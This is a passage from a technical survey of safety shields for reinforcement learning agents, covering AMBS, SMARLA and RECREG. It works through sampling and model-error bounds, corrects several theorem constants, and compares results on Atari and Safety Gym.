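m ≥ ln(40) / 0.005 = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8.

The shield therefore needs 738 rollouts for each decision. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 would require four times as many. The number of rollouts doesn't depend on the size of the state space, which makes sampling attractive for environments that a model checker can't handle.

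Their method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), allows an action if the estimated probability of staying safe is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Here Δ is the permitted risk, and ε is a margin for error in the estimate. In their Atari experiments, they set Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09 and used 512 rollouts. The estimate had to be at least 0.99, so the shield overrode the agent if six or more rollouts contained a violation.

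For a perfect model, 512 rollouts are more than enough. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible risk, so its bound is loose when the risk is near zero. If five of 512 rollouts contain a violation, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound on the risk of about 2.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

AMBS also differs from latent shielding by adding a backup policy and two networks called *safety critics*. The backup policy is trained separately, only to avoid violations, and takes over when the shield overrides the agent. The rollouts have only 15 steps because errors accumulate in longer ones, so the shield uses the critics to estimate later danger and look 30 steps ahead. It takes the lower of their two estimates to avoid being too cautious, but this means it can miss a danger that only one critic detects.

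Even an exact estimate would cover only the next 30 steps, so the permitted risks can still add up over a longer run.

### The error that more rollouts cannot remove

Rollouts from a learned model estimate the risk in that model, which may differ from the real risk. Suppose the real robot has an accident with probability 0.001 at every step, because of a danger that the model doesn't include. Every rollout is safe, so the estimated risk is zero whether the shield uses 738 rollouts or a million. The real risk grows with the horizon:

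| Steps | Estimated risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.632 |

To bound this error in general, let α be the largest difference, for any current state, between the real and the predicted probability of any set of next states. This is the *total variation distance*. We can then run the real process and the model side by side so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. After n steps they have stayed together with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ, so their risks differ by at most

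1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ nα.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the forerunner of AMBS, left this error to future work. In the later paper, Goodall and Belardinelli split the permitted error equally between the model and sampling. The sampling error must then be at most ε/2, which raises the number of rollouts in the example from 738 to 2,952.

For the model, their theorem requires α ≤ ε/n, but this limit is twice as high as it should be. Their proof compares the average distribution of states over the horizon, which gives an error of at most nα/2. But whether a violation occurs depends on the whole run, and in the example with the missing danger, the error is almost nα. The argument works if α ≤ ε/(2n), so for ε = 0.05 and 30 steps, the model must be accurate to within 0.00083 at every step.

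*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) states the condition using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The KL divergence must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2n), so this later version has the right constant.

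### Who checks the model?

For a small environment without hidden states, it is possible to calculate how much data makes the model accurate enough. The 2023 paper's bound requires

(|S|² / α²) · ln(2|A||S| / δ)

tries of each relevant action in a state. For the robot's 25 cells and four actions, with α = 0.00083 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7.5 billion. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the dependence on |S| is unwieldy and point out that |S| can be replaced by the number of possible next states if that is small. With four possible next states, about 150 million tries are enough.

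No such calculation exists for the world models in their experiments. Instead, they show that the difference between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state is at least as large as the corresponding difference for the next real state. Training reduces the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution q and the prediction p, so it also reduces an upper bound on the error in the predicted distribution of the next real state.

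This is a good reason to use a world model, but not a guarantee, because training makes the average error on recorded data small, while the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that a limit for the states relevant to safety might be enough. But a shield is meant to keep the agent away from many of those states, so they may be rare in the data.

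The result also assumes that the latent state preserves everything the history reveals about the real state. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would be perfectly predictable, so p and q would agree, but the shield couldn't recognise any danger. Reconstructing the images discourages this extreme case, but it doesn't ensure that the latent state includes an object that covers only a few pixels, even if safety depends on that object.

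The theorem assumes that the program can determine whether a simulated state is safe. In practice, the label network predicts this, and its mistakes are a further source of error that the bound doesn't include.

### Atari games and simulated robots

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games. They added it to DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that trains its agent inside a world model. Each agent took 10 million steps.

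| | Violations without shield | Violations with AMBS | Best score without shield | Best score with AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21 percent in Enduro and 97 percent in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, two agents without a world model or a shield had fewer violations than the AMBS agent. The large differences in score are less reliable, since each agent had only one run per game. When the same researchers repeated the Seaquest experiment in 2026 with five runs and slightly different rules, the average return was 2,350 with AMBS and 2,440 without a shield.

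In these games, avoiding violations often helps the agent score. That isn't so in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks where the shortest route to a goal may cross a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied AMBS there in 2024, results varied widely between runs. They suspect that the agent, which learned only from rewards and had no information about the danger, kept proposing the short route and the shield kept stopping it.

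They therefore added a penalty for expected violations to the agent's own training. They compared this version with DreamerV3 trained under an automatically adjusted penalty but without a shield, with five runs each:

| | Violations, penalty only | Violations, AMBS and penalty | Return, penalty only | Return, AMBS and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
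| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

AMBS prevented 43 to 63 percent of the violations but lowered the return. In a longer test of 10 million frames, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable. Two more elaborate versions were more stable. One builds on the probabilistic logic shields by Yang and colleagues, and the other gives less weight to the rewards from simulated runs that contain a violation.

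### Abstractions with a measurable error

AMBS needs an error limit for every state, which nobody can check for a large environment. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2022) uses an average error instead, which is easier to measure. The method starts with a trained policy for a continuous environment. A neural network then learns a map from the continuous states to finitely many latent states, an MDP on the latent states, and a simpler version of the policy. Training favours latent states that approximately satisfy bisimulation, the condition that merged states behave alike.

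Let L be the average distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next latent state, taken over the states and actions that occur under the simpler policy. Suppose that the latent states preserve the safety labels, and that a violation after t steps counts with weight γᵗ for some γ below 1. Let E be the average difference between this discounted risk in the real process and in the latent model. At each step, the prediction error adds at most L, and the difference at the next state is E on average, so

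E ≤ γ(L + E), and therefore E ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the risks differ by at most 0.099 on average.

Recorded transitions are enough to bound L. Each transition's score is 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that followed. The average score is an upper estimate of L, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its sampling error. The estimate can be close to L in a nearly deterministic environment, but in a random one it is too high even if the model is perfect. For a move on the slippery floor, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect model's estimate would be 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and the resulting bound on E would be far above 1.

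This kind of bound is better suited to checking a finished policy than to shielding an agent that is still learning. A different policy visits different states, so L has to be measured again. An average of 0.001 can also include a completely wrong prediction in one state out of a thousand, and a new policy might visit that state often.

### Equal values, different risks

A trained agent has learned features that summarise its situation, called *Q-values*, which estimate how much return each action will bring. *SMARLA* (2023), by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, is a monitor that uses Q-values to predict violations but doesn't block actions. It groups states with similar Q-values, and a separate classifier learns from past episodes which groups tend to precede a violation. In three case studies, SMARLA predicted violations accurately, on average about halfway through an episode, which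 would leave time for another system to intervene.

There is no guarantee for these predictions, because states with equal Q-values can have different risks. Suppose that going east brings a certain return of 5 in one state. In another, it brings a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and leads to an accident with a return of −40 with probability 0.1. The expected return there is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5.

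The two states have the same Q-value for going east, but the risk is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If their other Q-values are also equal, SMARLA puts them in the same group. A larger penalty for accidents would separate these two states, but it could give the second state the same Q-values as another state with a different combination of reward and risk.

The classifier can still be useful, because in many environments a low Q-value indicates danger. It can also use the groups that the agent visited earlier in the episode, which may distinguish states that currently look the same. But its accuracy applies to the agent it was trained on. If the agent keeps learning, its Q-values and the groups change.

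### Asking whether the agent could still recover

The most recent of these methods is RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2026. Like AMBS, it trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. But when RECREG's shield simulates what follows a proposed action, it assumes that the backup policy takes over, whereas AMBS assumes that the task policy continues.

For example, the cart from earlier might be 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s, with an untrained task policy that always coasts. AMBS predicts a crash within four seconds and overrides the agent at once. RECREG lets the cart coast for another second, because the backup policy could then still stop it 4 metres from the wall. RECREG gives the agent more freedom to learn, and its decision doesn't depend on a task policy that changes throughout training.

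The backup policy has to minimize the probability of a violation, but ordinary discounting gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation in 200 steps counts only 0.13 times as much as an immediate one. A policy that makes a violation certain after 200 steps would therefore score better than one with a 20 percent risk of an immediate violation and no risk afterwards. RECREG starts discounting only after a violation, so every run with a violation counts equally.

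For rules that depend on past events, RECREG tracks the specification automaton's state, as other shields do. If the shield rejects an action, the task policy's learning algorithm assigns that action a value of zero. Because all rewards must be zero or positive, this is the lowest possible value, so the task policy has no incentive to keep proposing the action.

### What RECREG proves

The main theorem gives conditions under which the probability of a violation in a whole run is at most ε. The designer gives each step t a limit ε_t, and the limits must add up to no more than ε. The shield allows an action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. The backup policy must also have a risk below ε from the start. The theorem holds for any task policy, trained or not.

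However, the proof leaves out the risk that remains while the backup policy is in control. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a run has 100 steps, each with a risk limit of 0.0005. The robot starts in a place where it falls with probability 0.049 on the first step, whatever it does. The shield rejects every proposal there, so the backup policy acts. If the robot survives, the task policy can take a risk of almost 0.0005 at each of the remaining 99 steps, which brings the total risk to about 0.095.

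The sound limit is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, and this total can be almost 2ε. To keep the total within ε, the designer has to include the initial risk in the sum. If the initial risk is zero, the theorem is correct as stated.

Equal step limits are also very strict. With a total limit of 0.19 and a 10-step run, each step has a limit of 0.019, so the robot could never go east from (2, 3). The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall allows two attempts under the same total limit.

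Goodall and Belardinelli therefore describe a less strict rule. The limit starts at ε, and after each step the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of the action and adjusts the rest for the fact that the agent has survived. In the robot example, the first attempt leaves (0.19 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.1, the same as the violation budget. But this rule can permit too much risk if an action makes later danger more likely. Suppose the limit is just above 0.1 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with an unavoidable later risk of 0.2 or to a safe state. Its risk is 0.1, so the shield allows it, and nothing is subtracted because the immediate risk is zero. In the safe state, the agent may then take another risk of 0.1, for a total of

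0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The violation budget avoids this because the agent has to assign 0.2 to the dangerous state in advance, which leaves almost nothing for the safe one.

### Finding the risk without a model

The theorem requires the shield to have access to the risk of each action. Of RECREG's three versions, the exact one calculates this risk from known transition probabilities, the model-based one estimates those probabilities from counts, and the model-free one learns the risk directly from experience.

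The last two look only H steps ahead. They assume that if an action's risk over an unlimited run reaches the limit ε_t, its risk within H steps does too. This is reasonable for a submarine running out of oxygen, because the danger appears within a known time, but wrong for an action that leads to an inescapable state with an accident probability of 0.001 at every later step. An accident is then certain eventually, but the risk within 30 steps is only about 3 percent.

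The model-based guarantee needs even more samples than the 7.6 million tries per action and cell calculated earlier. That figure used an error of 0.05 in the risk, but the theorem requires the error to be smaller than the limit for a single step. If a total limit of 0.05 is divided equally over 100 steps, the error must be below 0.0005, and the number of tries per action and cell rises to about 76 billion.

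Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the task policy converges to the best policy the shield permits. For the versions that learn the risk, the proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A working shield blocks those dangerous actions, so the result doesn't apply to an agent that stays safe while it learns.

### What the RECREG experiments found

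The first experiments used small environments where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. The exact version earned more reward than the violation-budget shield in all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They attribute the difference to the budget shield's large action space, since its agent must also choose a budget for every possible next state. In media streaming, the exact version completed 95.1 percent of episodes without a violation, slightly below the required 96 percent but within the margin of error.

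The detailed results for the two learned versions, averaged over 10 runs, are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. Each version met the safety requirement in five of nine tasks. Most shortfalls were between half a percentage point and about two points. The largest was in a small Pac-Man maze that required 99 percent safety, where the model-free version reached 89.4 percent. The model-based version reached 98.4 percent there, but its average return was 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the model-free version.

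For images, RECREG uses DreamerV3's world model and the same kind of rollouts as AMBS. It runs 512 simulations of the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and overrides the agent if more than 1 percent contain a predicted violation. The network's memory replaces the automaton, so the network must learn to track rules such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

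The table shows averages over five runs, with violations given per 10,000 steps. The first Seaquest rule forbids surfacing without a diver, running out of oxygen and being hit. The second is the 30-step rule.

| | Violations: no shield | AMBS | RECREG | Return: no shield | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, first rule | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2,440 | 2,350 | 3,140 |
| Seaquest, 30-step rule | 17.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2,440 | 2,480 | 2,700 |
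| PointGoal1 | 562 | 38 | 50 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 1,880 | 126 | 213 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 836 | 55 | 37 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

RECREG earned more reward than AMBS in every task but had more violations in four of the five. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers call the two methods "almost inseparable" in Safety Gym. Both methods prevented most violations in every task except the one with the first Seaquest rule. An agent without a shield already follows that rule fairly well because doing so helps it score.

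The main theorem doesn't cover these experiments, even with the correction for the initial risk. The limit was 0.01 at every step, and an episode of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the limits could add up to 270 instead of staying below 1. The shield also relied on a world model whose error nobody had bounded.
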